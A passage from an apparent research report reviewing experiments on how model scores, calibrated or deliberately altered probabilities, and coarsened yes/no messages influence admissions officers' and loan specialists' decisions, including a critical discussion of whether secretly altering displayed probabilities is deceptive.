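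When two models give opposite yes-or-no answers about a person, one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements can't exceed their combined errors. Models with error rates of 10% and 11% can disagree about at most 21% of people, and this maximum falls as the models become more accurate. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that in medicine, higher-capacity models conflicted less because they were more accurate.

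Disagreement can still be large in practice. Using a well-known set of US criminal records, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different answer for over 17% of people. However, they had searched for the model that disagreed most, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the problem may be far less severe than such worst cases suggest.

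*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make identical yes-or-no predictions but estimate one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. If these were probabilities of default, a lender that required at least an 83% chance of repayment would approve this applicant with the first model (about 91%) and deny her with the second (60%).

Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, measured this instability at the university later featured in the experiment's report. They trained the same kind of model 1,000 times, each on a different random resample of past applications, and recorded which applicants it ranked in the top fifth. Only 9% of applicants were in the top fifth in nearly every version, and 60% were nearly always outside it. For the remaining 31%, the result depended on the resample. So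 more than half of the top fifth in any one version were applicants whom another version could easily have left out.

### What the officers saw and decided

The university used SAT and ACT scores to decide which applications to read first, but needed another method after it made the tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) developed a model that estimates an applicant's chance of admission from the rest of the application form. They trained it on the university's past decisions, so it predicts whether admissions officers will admit an applicant, not how well the applicant will do as a student. A comparable model in lending would predict whether a loan officer will approve an application, not whether the borrower will repay.

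Officers in the experiment saw a score from 1 to 10 instead of a probability. A 10 meant that the applicant was in the top tenth of the pool by predicted chance of admission. The 2023 paper had argued against showing individual probabilities. It points out that in a group with a 90% admission rate, nine in ten applicants might be certain to get in and the rest certain to be rejected, for reasons missing from the model's data. The models in the experiment had no access to recommendation letters or counsellors' reports, which the officers could read.

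Officers used the score to help set their priorities before reading the applications, for example by taking higher-scoring ones earlier. According to Lee, Harvey and colleagues, a seasonal reader and then a member of the admissions staff review each application at this university. No score admitted or eliminated anyone automatically. The experiment's outcome was the final admission decision, and the university admitted 5.44% of the applicants in the sample.

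### How the randomization worked

The researchers trained Model 1 on applications from 2020–21 and Model 2 on applications from 2019–20 and 2020–21. They otherwise built the two models the same way. On early applicants from the year of the experiment, Model 1 had an AUC of 0.81 and Model 2 had an AUC of 0.82. The researchers couldn't tell whether Model 2 would continue to perform slightly better, because its older data might have become outdated.

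The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73.2% of the total. For these applicants, the scores differed by an average of about two points on the ten-point scale. Disagreement was most common in the middle of the scale and least common at the ends.

Suppose Model 1 gives an applicant a 6 and Model 2 gives her an 8. Before anyone reads her application, a random draw with equal odds selects one of the two scores. The officers see only that score and don't know which model produced it. They then read the application and decide as usual. Across many such applicants, those shown with an 8 and those shown with a 6 should be alike in everything except the displayed score, so the difference in their admission rates measures the effect of the score.

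The researchers call this effect algorithmic sensitivity:

algorithmic sensitivity = admission rate with the higher score shown − admission rate with the lower score shown

The researchers calculate sensitivity only for applicants whose two scores differ. If officers admitted 40% of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 30% when they saw the lower one, sensitivity would be 10 percentage points. Zero would mean that the choice of score made no difference on average, and a negative value would mean that officers admitted applicants less often when they saw the higher score. Calculating sensitivity doesn't require knowing which decision was correct.

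Each applicant received a score from a model that the university could reasonably have used for everyone. This avoided deliberately giving some applicants worse scores, which would have been unethical.

### The effect on admissions

The researchers estimated the effect separately for applicants whom Model 1 favoured and those whom Model 2 favoured, then took the weighted average.

| Applicants | Number | Admitted, lower score shown | Admitted, higher score shown | Difference in points (standard error) |
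|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.20% | 4.48% | +0.29 (0.48) |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 3.71% | 4.27% | +0.56 (0.46) |
| All who received different scores | 14,305 | 3.96% | 4.38% | +0.42 (0.33) |

The 95% confidence interval for the combined effect runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. The researchers conclude that they can rule out effects larger than roughly one point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect at the top of the interval would raise an applicant's chance by about a quarter, from 4% to 5%. The experiment therefore rules out officers simply following the score, but not a modest advantage for applicants who happened to get a favorable score.

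If officers followed the scores, larger gaps between the two scores should have had larger effects. In the paper's breakdown by gap, the effects printed for cases where Model 1 gave the higher score have the wrong sign, according to the admission rates beside them. Correcting the signs and combining these cases with those where Model 1 gave the lower score gives effects of −0.5 percentage points for a gap of one, +1.2 for two, +2.4 for three, +0.4 for four and −4.3 for five. The effect at a gap of three is larger than chance would usually produce, but the effects don't rise steadily with the gap, which supports the researchers' overall reading. Some also depend on very few people. At a gap of five, officers admitted one applicant with the higher score shown and eleven with the lower.

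Most applicants whose two scores differed had little chance of admission with either score, which could hide an effect. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for the 3,561 applicants with differing scores, at least one of which was a 9 or 10. They report an average effect of −0.5 percentage points, but the admission rates they list imply +0.5. Either way, the estimate is uncertain by about two points in each direction. Officers admitted about 9% of these applicants, so the analysis can't rule out a meaningful advantage for strong candidates.

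The researchers found no statistically significant effect in any demographic group. The largest estimate was +1.6 points (standard error 1.2) for applicants from underrepresented minorities, compared with +0.3 (standard error 0.3) for all other applicants. The estimates were +0.5 for applicants who were the first in their family to attend college, +0.6 for men and close to zero for women. Model 2 gave both minority and first-generation applicants scores about half a point higher on average than Model 1 did, even though the two models were similarly accurate overall.

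### What a comparison with no score would miss

If the university had instead shown scores for only half of the applications, officers might have admitted more applicants with high scores and fewer with low ones, leaving the average admission rate unchanged despite many different decisions. The researchers could have checked for this by comparing applicants at each score level, but they couldn't have told whether officers were responding to the number itself or whether seeing any score had changed how they read applications, for instance by drawing attention to grades. In the actual experiment, every application came with a score, so the experiment can't detect an effect that both models' scores had in common.

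The randomization also makes it possible to tell whether the scores influenced officers' decisions or merely agreed with them. Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often, but this would happen even if no officer had looked at a score, because the models predict admission decisions. The researchers nonetheless take the pattern as evidence that the scores influenced decisions.

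The researchers regard positive sensitivity as a sign of over-reliance, since both scores are equally defensible. That conclusion is too strong for an individual officer, who sees only one score and can't know that another model disagrees. If the score adds information that isn't in the application, she has good reason to give it some weight. A large effect would have shown that some people's admission depended on which model the university chose, but not that the officers had reasoned badly.

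### Why the score made so little difference

Officers may have ignored the score, or they may have taken it seriously at first and then corrected it after reading the essays and letters. Either would produce an average effect near zero. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which happened, because they had no record of how individual officers used the score.

The amount of information in the application could plausibly explain either behaviour. An officer who has read everything the model used, plus letters it didn't have, gains little from its estimate. The university also described the score as a rough guide to where to direct attention, not as advice to admit or reject. Having two people review each application may also have helped, because the second could correct a first impression that the score had influenced. The experiment didn't vary any of these conditions, so it can't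 show which mattered.

Lee, Harvey and colleagues had assumed that officers fill places as they read, so the class could be full before they reach equally good applicants further down the list. If officers read in order of the displayed scores, a higher score could have helped an applicant just by getting her read sooner. The estimated effect of the score was small even though it would include that advantage.

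### How far the result applies to lending

A bank could use the same design with an old and a new version of its scoring model. It could show loan officers the score from one version, picked at random, and compare approval rates for applicants on whom the versions disagree. It could also check whether the approved loans were repaid. The university has no single outcome like that, because admissions officers choose a class with several goals in mind.

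The small effect is less likely to carry over to lending. Admissions officers have letters that the model lacks, but a loan officer may have less information than the model uses, and so may do better by following it closely. Field evidence from lenders appears later in this report.

Admissions also differ from lending because places are limited. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2023) points out that whether a student gets in depends on who else applies. In its example, admitting one cellist reduces other cellists' chances because the orchestra also needs other players. When class size is fixed, generous scores can change who gets a place but have little effect on how many people do. A bank with enough funds can approve every applicant above its threshold, so a model that overestimates repayment could increase the total number of loans.

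A lender's choice of model can matter even if its staff are as hard to sway as these officers. At the German banks described earlier, a different model might rate an applicant yellow instead of red, giving her an individual review she would not otherwise get.

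## Calibrated probabilities and probabilities altered to fit human perception

Staff who see an 80% chance of repayment may act as if the chance were lower, even when the figure matches past repayment rates. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibrating a loan model changes people's decisions. They also tested a display that altered the model's estimates to offset the way people weigh probabilities. Calibration alone changed little, but the altered numbers brought decisions more in line with the model. It is less clear whether the decisions improved, and showing staff altered numbers could be criticized as deceptive.

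### The loan experiment

Nizri and colleagues used a public dataset of 255,347 loans to train a neural network on 18 facts about each borrower and loan. They calibrated it with isotonic regression, a method that replaces the model's outputs with observed frequencies without reversing the order of any two applicants. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 6.4 percentage points to 0.6. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions barely changed, from 80.5% to 80.6%.

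The participants were 175 US workers on Mechanical Turk, who played loan officers. Each of the five displays went to 35 of them.

| Display | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | The network's original repayment probability |
| Calibrated | The probability after isotonic regression |
| Corrected calibrated | The calibrated probability, altered to offset how people weigh probabilities |
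| Corrected uncalibrated | The original probability, altered in the same way |
| Random | Numbers like those in the corrected calibrated display, with loan outcomes drawn at random |

Each participant judged 20 loans. They read the details, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the model's repayment probability and could revise the rating. Next they learned whether the borrower had repaid. Finally, they had to recall the prediction and the outcome and rate their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

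Participants received $2 plus a bonus. A rating of 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents if the borrower defaulted, and a rating of 4 earned or lost 5 cents. A rating of 1 earned 10 cents if the borrower defaulted and lost 10 cents if the borrower repaid, and a rating of 2 earned or lost 5 cents. A rating of 3 earned nothing and lost nothing.

In a parallel task, another 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. They had no weather data of their own and each received a flat $1.

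### How the correction works

The correction comes from prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options that Kahneman and Tversky (1979) set out in *Prospect Theory*. In this theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. The weight is generally lower than the probability, except when the probability is low. Nizri and colleagues use a formula for these weights from Tversky and Kahneman (1992):

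w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight, and γ sets the strength of the distortion, with no distortion at γ = 1. Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71 and treat the weight as the probability that the person perceives. For a stated 90%, the numerator is 0.9^0.71, or about 0.928, and the denominator is about 1.177, so the weight is about 0.79. On that reading, someone who sees 90% acts as if it were about 79%.

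To make a person act on 80%, the display has to show the number whose weight is 0.80, which is about 91%. No simple formula gives this number exactly, so Nizri and colleagues use an approximation:

displayed number ≈ p^(1/γ) / (p^(1/γ) + (1 − p)^(1/γ))^(1/γ)

They report an average error of less than one percentage point over the range from 0 to 100%. The errors are larger at high probabilities, where a lender's better applicants fall. The table gives values calculated from the two formulas.

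| Model's estimate | Weight if shown unaltered | Exact correction | Approximate correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| 90% | 79% | 97% | 100% |
| 95% | 86% | 99% | 101% |

For an estimate of 80%, the approximation gives 94%, which a person with the assumed weights would treat as 85%. For estimates above about 91%, it gives values over 100%. Software that capped these at 100% would show an applicant with a one in twelve chance of default as certain to repay.

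The result also depends on which probability the designer corrects. The network estimated the probability of default, while participants saw the probability of repayment. The formula changes a 20% default probability to 13%, which implies an 87% chance of repayment, but it changes the equivalent 80% repayment probability to 94%. The two results differ because the weights for repayment and default don't add up to 100%.

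### What changed in the experiment

Nizri and colleagues measured how closely decisions followed the model by correlating its predictions with each participant's ratings, then averaging the correlations for each display. A correlation of 1 means the ratings rise in a straight line with the predictions, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Calibration changed the correlation very little, raising it marginally in the rain task and lowering it slightly in the loan task. The corrected calibrated display had the highest correlation in both tasks, and its advantage over the plain calibrated display was statistically significant in the loan task. Nizri and colleagues present the correlations in charts without stating their values, so it is hard to judge whether the advantage is large enough to matter to a lender.

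Stated trust did not differ significantly between displays, except that it was lower for the random one. It also did not change significantly between the first loan and the last. If the altered numbers made people rely on the model more, they did so without significantly raising stated trust.

In the loan task, the corrected calibrated display did not differ significantly from the corrected uncalibrated one, but correcting the uncalibrated model brought only a negligible improvement over leaving it alone. With 35 people per display, the loan results don't show whether the correction depends on calibration. In the rain task, the 2025 paper reports that the corrected calibrated display did significantly better than every other display. In a short version published under the same title, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026) claim a significant advantage in both tasks only over displays without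 the correction.

The experiment was also a weak test of calibration. The network's original probabilities were off by only about six percentage points on average, so calibration had little to correct. The correction for human perception moved an 80% estimate by 14 points, and this larger change had a larger effect. Calibration could matter more for a model whose probabilities are less accurate.

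### Correlation and decision quality

A higher correlation doesn't mean better decisions, even under the experiment's own bonus rule. For an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, a rating of 5 earns 2 cents on average, a 4 earns 1 cent and a 3 earns nothing. The best-paid rating is 5 for everyone above 50% and 1 for everyone below, so participants who raise their ratings gradually with the probability earn less on average. The table shows this for four applicants with repayment probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

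| Participant | Ratings for the four applicants | Correlation with the model | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model gradually | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 10 cents |
| Earns the most | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 0.89 | 16 cents |

A participant whose ratings track the model perfectly earns less than one who rates every loan 5 or 1 according to the calibrated model. Someone using that approach would have been right 80.6% of the time and averaged about $1.22. Comparing bonuses between the displays would have tested the correction more directly, but Nizri and colleagues report only the average for all 175 people, which was 31 cents. Even if the people with random outcomes earned nothing, the other four groups averaged only about 39 cents, so they missed most of the money available. The results don't show whether the correction helped participants earn more.

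Nizri and colleagues also don't specify whether they correlated the ratings with the displayed numbers or with the model's estimates before the correction. The correction pushes most numbers towards 0% or 100%, and this alone can change a correlation. If the second participant in the table gave the same ratings after seeing the altered numbers 13%, 40%, 71% and 94%, the correlation with the displayed numbers would be 0.91 instead of 0.89.

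The random display was meant to rule out this kind of explanation. It used similar numbers to the corrected calibrated display but produced a significantly lower correlation, so Nizri and colleagues conclude that the numbers alone can't account for their result. But participants saw each outcome, so those with the random display could notice that the predictions were worthless and stop following them. The comparison therefore shows that people respond to a model's track record, but not what difference it makes to alter the numbers from a model that works.

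### One correction for everyone

The value of 0.71 is an estimate for US respondents from *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2017), which covered risk preferences in 53 countries. The results differ by gender and culture, and a national average is weak evidence about a particular loan officer. Tversky and Kahneman also point out that people's willingness to bet depends on the source of the uncertainty, so weights estimated from a general survey may not apply to a model's forecast about a borrower. Nizri and colleagues acknowledge using a standard value and plan to estimate it for particular tasks.

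Errors in the correction can cost a lender money. Suppose again that a repaid loan earns 1,000 and a default loses 5,000, so the decision threshold is 83%. An applicant with an 85% chance of repaying has an expected profit of 100. An officer with the assumed weights treats an unaltered 85% as 73% and rejects the applicant, so this officer could benefit from a correction.

The lender expects to lose 200 on an applicant at 80%, but the approximate formula displays 94%. An officer who takes percentages literally would reject the loan if shown 80%, but approves it when shown 94%. An officer with exactly the assumed weights treats 94% as 85% and also approves it, because of the error in the approximation. That officer would have rejected the loan if shown the exact correction of 91%.

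This kind of correction also can't add information that the original number lacks. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, in some cases, no sensible rule for combining a perfectly calibrated probability with one's own judgement leads to the best decisions. A rule is sensible here if it never makes people less willing to act when the model's confidence or their own increases.

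For example, suppose an officer has a good impression of half the applicants at each displayed probability and a bad impression of the rest. Among applicants displayed at 60%, 90% of those who made a good impression repay, compared with 30% of the others. Among those displayed at 80%, the rates are 75% and 85%. Both displayed values are correct on average, and applicants who make a good impression repay more often overall. But if approval requires at least an 83% chance of repayment, the officer should approve an applicant who made a good impression and is displayed at 60%, and reject one who made a good impression and is displayed at 80%. Few people would do that, and displaying 94% instead of 80% would make it harder.

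### Evidence that exaggeration can help

The argument for altering a probability is that showing people the model's actual estimate can lead them to make worse decisions. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, give the example of a loan manager who is more cautious than is good for the company. The model estimates an 80% chance of repayment, but the manager treats this as 67%. If the software has learned this habit from the manager's past decisions, it can display 94%, which the manager treats as 80%.

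Xu and Dean use a different weighting formula, in which the manager acts on the square root of the stated odds. An 80% chance is 4:1, so the manager acts on 2:1, or 67%. To make the manager act on 4:1, the software has to display 16:1, or 94%. The formula used by Nizri and colleagues predicts almost the same reaction to 80%, a weight of 68%. But under that formula, the software has to display 91% rather than 94% to make the manager act on exactly 80%.

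In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested the effect of exaggerating the confidence of advice. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities a photograph showed or what income level a person had, and marked their confidence on a sliding scale. They then saw advice on the same scale and could change their answer. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, who had worked without help, and it was roughly calibrated.

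Participants in the first round of data collection changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to train a model that predicted when people would respond to advice and by how much, then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers. The resulting display kept the same recommended answer but made the advice look more certain. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an account of the study by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of raising 70% to 80%.

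In the main test, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 people in the US for each of four tasks and randomly gave them either the original or the exaggerated advice. Stanford HAI reports that exaggeration raised accuracy by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. In a repeat with people in the UK, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher with exaggerated advice on dating paintings and 1.7 points higher on identifying cities. The improvement was statistically significant in the pooled data from both countries.

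Exaggerating the advice helped because the advice was more accurate than the participants. In the first round, participants working alone were right 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the task, while the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time. People who give such advice too little weight will improve on average if something pushes them towards it. The gains were largest on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. But exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive, and it doesn't help people recognise when their own judgement is better. A loan officer who knows relevant facts that the model lacks could give those facts too little weight. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or examine whether people adapt to exaggerated advice over time.

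Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, warn against distorting confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 points when right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence, but by 2 points when the labels were reversed. This is strong evidence that people follow confidence labels, but it doesn't refute Vodrahalli and colleagues, whose exaggeration preserved the order of the advice from least to most certain. Fregosi and colleagues reversed that order, which is a much more damaging kind of miscalibration.

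Whether an altered probability should overstate or understate a model's confidence can also depend on its purpose. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with predictions from a model that was right 94% of the time, and then worked without it. Those who had seen probabilities that understated the model's confidence became better calibrated, because they gave fewer answers near 0% and 100%, while those who had seen well-calibrated probabilities did not improve. Vodrahalli and colleagues had found that overstating confidence helped people while they could see the advice. A lender that wanted both good decisions today and well-calibrated staff later might need to overstate confidence for the first goal and understate it for the second.

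### The objection from deception

A displayed probability of 94% means that about 94 in 100 similar borrowers repay. If the true figure is 80, the display is false, and the officer may use it for more than the decision its designers had in mind, such as setting an interest rate, explaining a refusal to a customer, or combining the number with new evidence. If the applicant mentions a pension that triples the odds of repayment, as in the earlier example, an officer starting from 80%, or 4:1, should arrive at 12:1, or 92%. Starting from the displayed 94%, or about 16:1, the officer would arrive at about 48:1, or 98%.

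Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead its users, and say they are not proposing the method for practical use. Xu and Dean worry that if a company secretly designs a decision aid to steer its staff, the designers get the decisions they want while the staff remain accountable for them. They call this "accountability laundering".

The main reply is that an accurate probability can also mislead, and that giving people the right impression matters more than displaying the exact number. If people predictably act on 80% as if it were 67%, displaying 80% leaves them with the wrong impression. Vodrahalli and colleagues similarly describe the alteration as a nudge that helps people absorb what a probability means. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that some errors are inevitable because a fallible person makes the final decision, and that even a well-calibrated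 AI can't prevent them if people ignore its vague advice.

Zou's point answers the complaint that exaggeration causes mistakes, but not the complaint that it is dishonest. The reply about misleading impressions is stronger, though it assumes that people misunderstand the number. Decision weights don't establish that, because researchers infer them from choices, and choices reflect caution as well as belief. Someone can know that 90% means nine times in ten and still prefer a certain $80 to a 90% chance of $100. If a loan officer understands the number but is cautious, showing a higher one creates a false belief in order to produce a bolder decision. A bank that wants its officers to take more risk can tell them so, or change the approval threshold openly.

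Disclosing the alteration would remove most of the deception but might also remove the benefit. A manager who knows the formula can turn 94% back into 80%, and may then treat it as 67% again. Xu and Dean analyse a harder case, in which the manager and the company want different outcomes. If a manager favours one group of applicants and doubles their odds, the software can display 2:1 for an applicant at 4:1, and the manager will then act on the true odds. Once the manager realises this and multiplies the displayed odds by four, the software has to display 1:1, and so on. The displayed numbers become less and less informative. Xu and Dean show that when each side anticipates the other, the software can convey only coarse information, such as the range in which the true value lies.

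A lender could avoid the problem by simplifying the estimate without altering it, for example by displaying only whether it is above 50%. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* argues that its results don't justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. The calibrated probability should remain available, and any altered version should be labeled with what it is and its purpose. Neither Nizri and colleagues nor Vodrahalli and colleagues compared a hidden alteration with a disclosed one, so their experiments don't show whether altered numbers would still influence people who knew they had been altered.

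## A yes or no in place of a percentage: an experiment with loan specialists

A lender can show staff only whether a repayment probability is above or below a cut-off, without altering the probability itself. The message "this applicant's score is above 50" is true whether the score is 51 or 99, and staff don't see which it is. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this approach calibrated coarsening when the designer picks the cut-off to improve decisions, and they tested it on 149 loan specialists. With a cut-off of 50%, the specialists made more accurate decisions than with the exact percentage or with no model. They would have been more accurate still if they had always followed the model. A similar study of fact-checking found no benefit from hiding the exact figure.

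### Why less information can help

Suppose half of all applicants repay. An officer reads an application, dislikes it and puts the odds of repayment at 1:2, or 33%. The model, using everything in the same application, gives 55%. The officer has no information that the model didn't use, so the best estimate is 55%, and with a decision threshold of 50% she should approve the loan. But she treats her impression as separate evidence, which counts the application twice. The model's 55% is odds of about 1.2:1. Multiplying these by her 1:2 gives about 0.6:1, or 38%, so she denies the loan.

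If she instead sees only "above 50%" and knows that 75% of such applicants repay, the odds are 3:1. Multiplying by 1:2 gives 3:2, or 60%, so she approves the loan. She makes the same mistake in both cases, but in the second it doesn't change her decision, because "above 50%" covers much stronger applicants as well as borderline ones.

The table adds two more officers who make this mistake. It assumes that 25% of applicants below the cut-off repay.

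| Officer's own odds | Model's estimate | Conclusion from the percentage | Conclusion from "above" or "below" 50% | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 55% | 38%, deny | 60%, approve | Approve |
| 2:1 | 45% | 62%, approve | 40%, deny | Deny |
| 1:4 | 95% | 83%, approve | 43%, deny | Approve |

The last row shows the drawback of coarsening. A score of 95% would have overcome this officer's bad impression, but "above 50%" would not. Coarsening therefore helps only if borderline scores like those in the first two rows are common enough to outweigh cases like the third.

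Double counting is only one reason someone might give a model too little weight. An officer who distrusts software would make similar errors, and a coarser message could correct them in the same way, so the designer doesn't need to know which bias is causing the errors.

### Where to put the cut-off

Dreyfuss and Hoong analyse the problem mathematically, with few assumptions about how people reason. Their main assumption is that a better score or a better application never makes an officer less willing to approve. An officer who combines the score and the application correctly should see the exact score, because hiding part of it can only make decisions worse.

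Some officers combine the model's score with their own impression of the applicant incorrectly. If the designer knew that impression, a yes-or-no message with a cut-off chosen for each applicant would always work better for these officers than the exact score. This result also assumes that the officer treats a range of scores as some average of the scores within it. For officers who trust the model too much and would deny the loan without its help, the right cut-off can remove the error completely. For officers who trust it far too little, the designer has to raise the cut-off until a "yes" is strong enough to persuade them, and some errors remain.

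In practice a designer rarely knows what an officer thinks of an applicant, so has to use one cut-off for everyone. Moving the cut-off changes which applicants get a "yes" and how persuasive the message is. With a cut-off of 70 instead of 50, a "yes" is stronger evidence but a "no" is weaker, and applicants who score 60 get a "no" although the lender should approve them.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best single cut-off is close to the lender's decision threshold. The result rests on two main conditions:

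- A small change in the cut-off has little effect on who follows the message. This is plausible, since few people would react differently to a cut-off of 52 than to one of 50.
- Among applicants near the cut-off, those whose officers follow the message are about as likely to repay as the rest. This holds roughly if the officers who ignore the message are split evenly between very good and very bad impressions. It holds exactly if officers know nothing that the model lacks.

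A further technical condition is that the curve relating the lender's expected payoff to the cut-off bends downwards throughout, so it has a single peak. The closer the two main conditions are to holding, the closer the best cut-off is to the threshold.

The proof compares yes-or-no messages only with each other. It doesn't show that the best of them beats the exact percentage when the designer doesn't know what officers think, so the experiment was needed. It also doesn't imply that 50% is the right cut-off for ordinary lending. The lender in the earlier examples, whose decision threshold is 83%, should put the cut-off near 83%.

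### The loan specialists and their task

The experiment ran in October and early November 2024. The 149 participants, all in the US, were loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. About 64% came through LinkedIn and the job site Indeed, 9% through the freelancing site Upwork and 26% through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers cut their target from 300 participants to 150 a few days before the start, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2024), where economists record their plans for trials.

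Participants judged real past applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. They saw eight facts about each: the loan amount, the yearly repayment, the applicant's age, income and months in the current job, and three outside credit scores. The researchers trained a model on Home Credit's records of about 300,000 applicants. The model used these eight facts and many others, and had an AUC of 0.79.

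After ten practice decisions without the model, participants made 50 more in five blocks of ten. Each block used a different display, in random order:

- the application alone
- the application and the model's repayment probability
- the application and a message giving the side of a 30% cut-off
- the same with a 50% cut-off
- the same with a 70% cut-off.

The messages took the form "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50" or "No, this applicant's AI score is below 50". The researchers told participants what share of applicants repaid, how the model worked and how accurate each message was. For each application, participants estimated the chance of repayment and then approved or denied the loan. In about four fifths of cases, they also gave an estimate before seeing the model's output, so the researchers could compare participants' own impressions with their final decisions.

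The specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision, on top of a fixed payment of $16 to $40 and a reward for accurate estimates. Following the model in all 50 cases would have earned them about $4.10 in decision bonuses, compared with about $3.39 at their unaided accuracy, so they had little to gain from working out how best to use the model.

### How accurate each display made them

The last column in this table compares each display with the 50% cut-off after allowing for differences between the applications people happened to see.

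| What specialists used | Correct decisions | Difference from the 50% cut-off, in points | Difference after adjusting for the applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application alone | 67.8% | −6.0 | −5.7 |
| Percentage | 69.8% | −4.0 | −2.9 |
| 30% cut-off | 68.8% | −5.0 | −4.0 |
| 50% cut-off | 73.8% | | |
| 70% cut-off | 66.6% | −7.2 | −5.8 |
| Model alone | 82% | | |

The specialists working without the AI forecast were barely more accurate than a policy of approving everyone, which would have been right 66% of the time. Showing them the forecast as a percentage raised their accuracy by two points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Showing a yes or no based on a 50% cut-off did significantly better than every other display.

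Loan specialists who saw the percentage were 12.2 points less accurate than the model alone. A yes or no based on a 50% cut-off closed 4.0 points of that gap, or 33%. Specialists with no forecast were 14.2 points less accurate than the model, and the yes or no closed 6.0 points of that gap, or 42%. Dreyfuss and Hoong give higher figures in places, describing the first share as 40% in one passage and as more than a third in another, and the second as more than half.

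The advantage over the percentage is also uncertain. The raw difference of 4.0 points has a standard error of 1.7, so the 95% confidence interval runs from under one point to over seven. Part of that difference seems to be luck, because the applicants people judged with the 50% cut-off were slightly more likely to have repaid. The adjusted difference is 2.9 points, which closes only about a quarter of the gap. Among the 96 specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the raw advantage was again 4.0 points, but the adjusted one was 1.8 and no longer statistically significant. Still, the 50% cut-off beat the percentage in each of the five blocks.

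### How the specialists used the model

Because the specialists had no information that the model lacked, their best policy was to approve every applicant with a score above 50, regardless of their own impressions. When they saw the percentage, however, they gave those impressions heavy weight and required a much higher score from applicants they disliked than from those they liked.

Most participants approved loans when their own final estimate was above 50% and denied them when it was below, which is what the payment rule rewarded. Their errors came mainly from how they arrived at the estimate, rather than from the caution that suits real lending.

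The 50% cut-off helped most with middling scores, as the theory predicts. For scores from 34 to 66, specialists were right 66% of the time with the cut-off, 58% with the percentage and 61% with no model. Seeing a middling percentage may even have made their decisions less accurate than seeing nothing, though the study was not designed to test this. For scores of 67 or more, the cut-off's advantage over the percentage was under three percentage points.

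Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants. Specialists approved about 83% of the applicants who had repaid when they saw the cut-off, and 77% when they saw the percentage. They denied 59% of those who had defaulted with the cut-off and 56% with the percentage. Dreyfuss and Hoong link this to lenders' training, which teaches staff to spot strong applicants more than to weed out weak ones.

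Specialists tended to do what the message implied when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%. Outside that range, where their opinions were stronger, they tended to follow their own estimate. When that estimate was 33% or lower, they were right about 58% of the time if they saw the cut-off or no model, and 59% if they saw the percentage. Nearly half of these applicants had repaid, but specialists who saw the 50% cut-off still turned down about nine in ten of them.

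Separate puzzles gave some evidence about why the cut-off helped. In one, participants estimated the chance that a bicycle was defective after an inspector who is right 75% of the time had called it defective. In another, an AI machine with the same accuracy made the call. The researchers divided each person's answer about the machine by their answer about the inspector. For the 113 people at or below the median ratio, the cut-off beat the percentage by 4.4 points. For the 36 above it, who gave the machine relatively more credence, the percentage did 2.7 points better, though that could be chance. The contrast supports the idea that replacing a percentage with a yes or no works by making people give more weight to a model they would otherwise discount. Answers to a similar puzzle about double counting did not clearly predict who benefited.

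### Speed, and what people chose for themselves

With the 50% cut-off, specialists took an average of 42.6 seconds per application, about three seconds (7%) less than with the percentage. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the researchers had not chosen the sample size to test for a difference in time.

At the end, participants chose the help they wanted for two further decisions. Of the 149, 69 chose the percentage, 45 chose a yes-or-no message with a cut-off they set themselves, and 35 chose no AI. So just over half chose to get less information than the percentage gives. Of those who chose no AI, 40% had never used AI before, compared with 22% of those who chose a message and 17% of those who chose the percentage.

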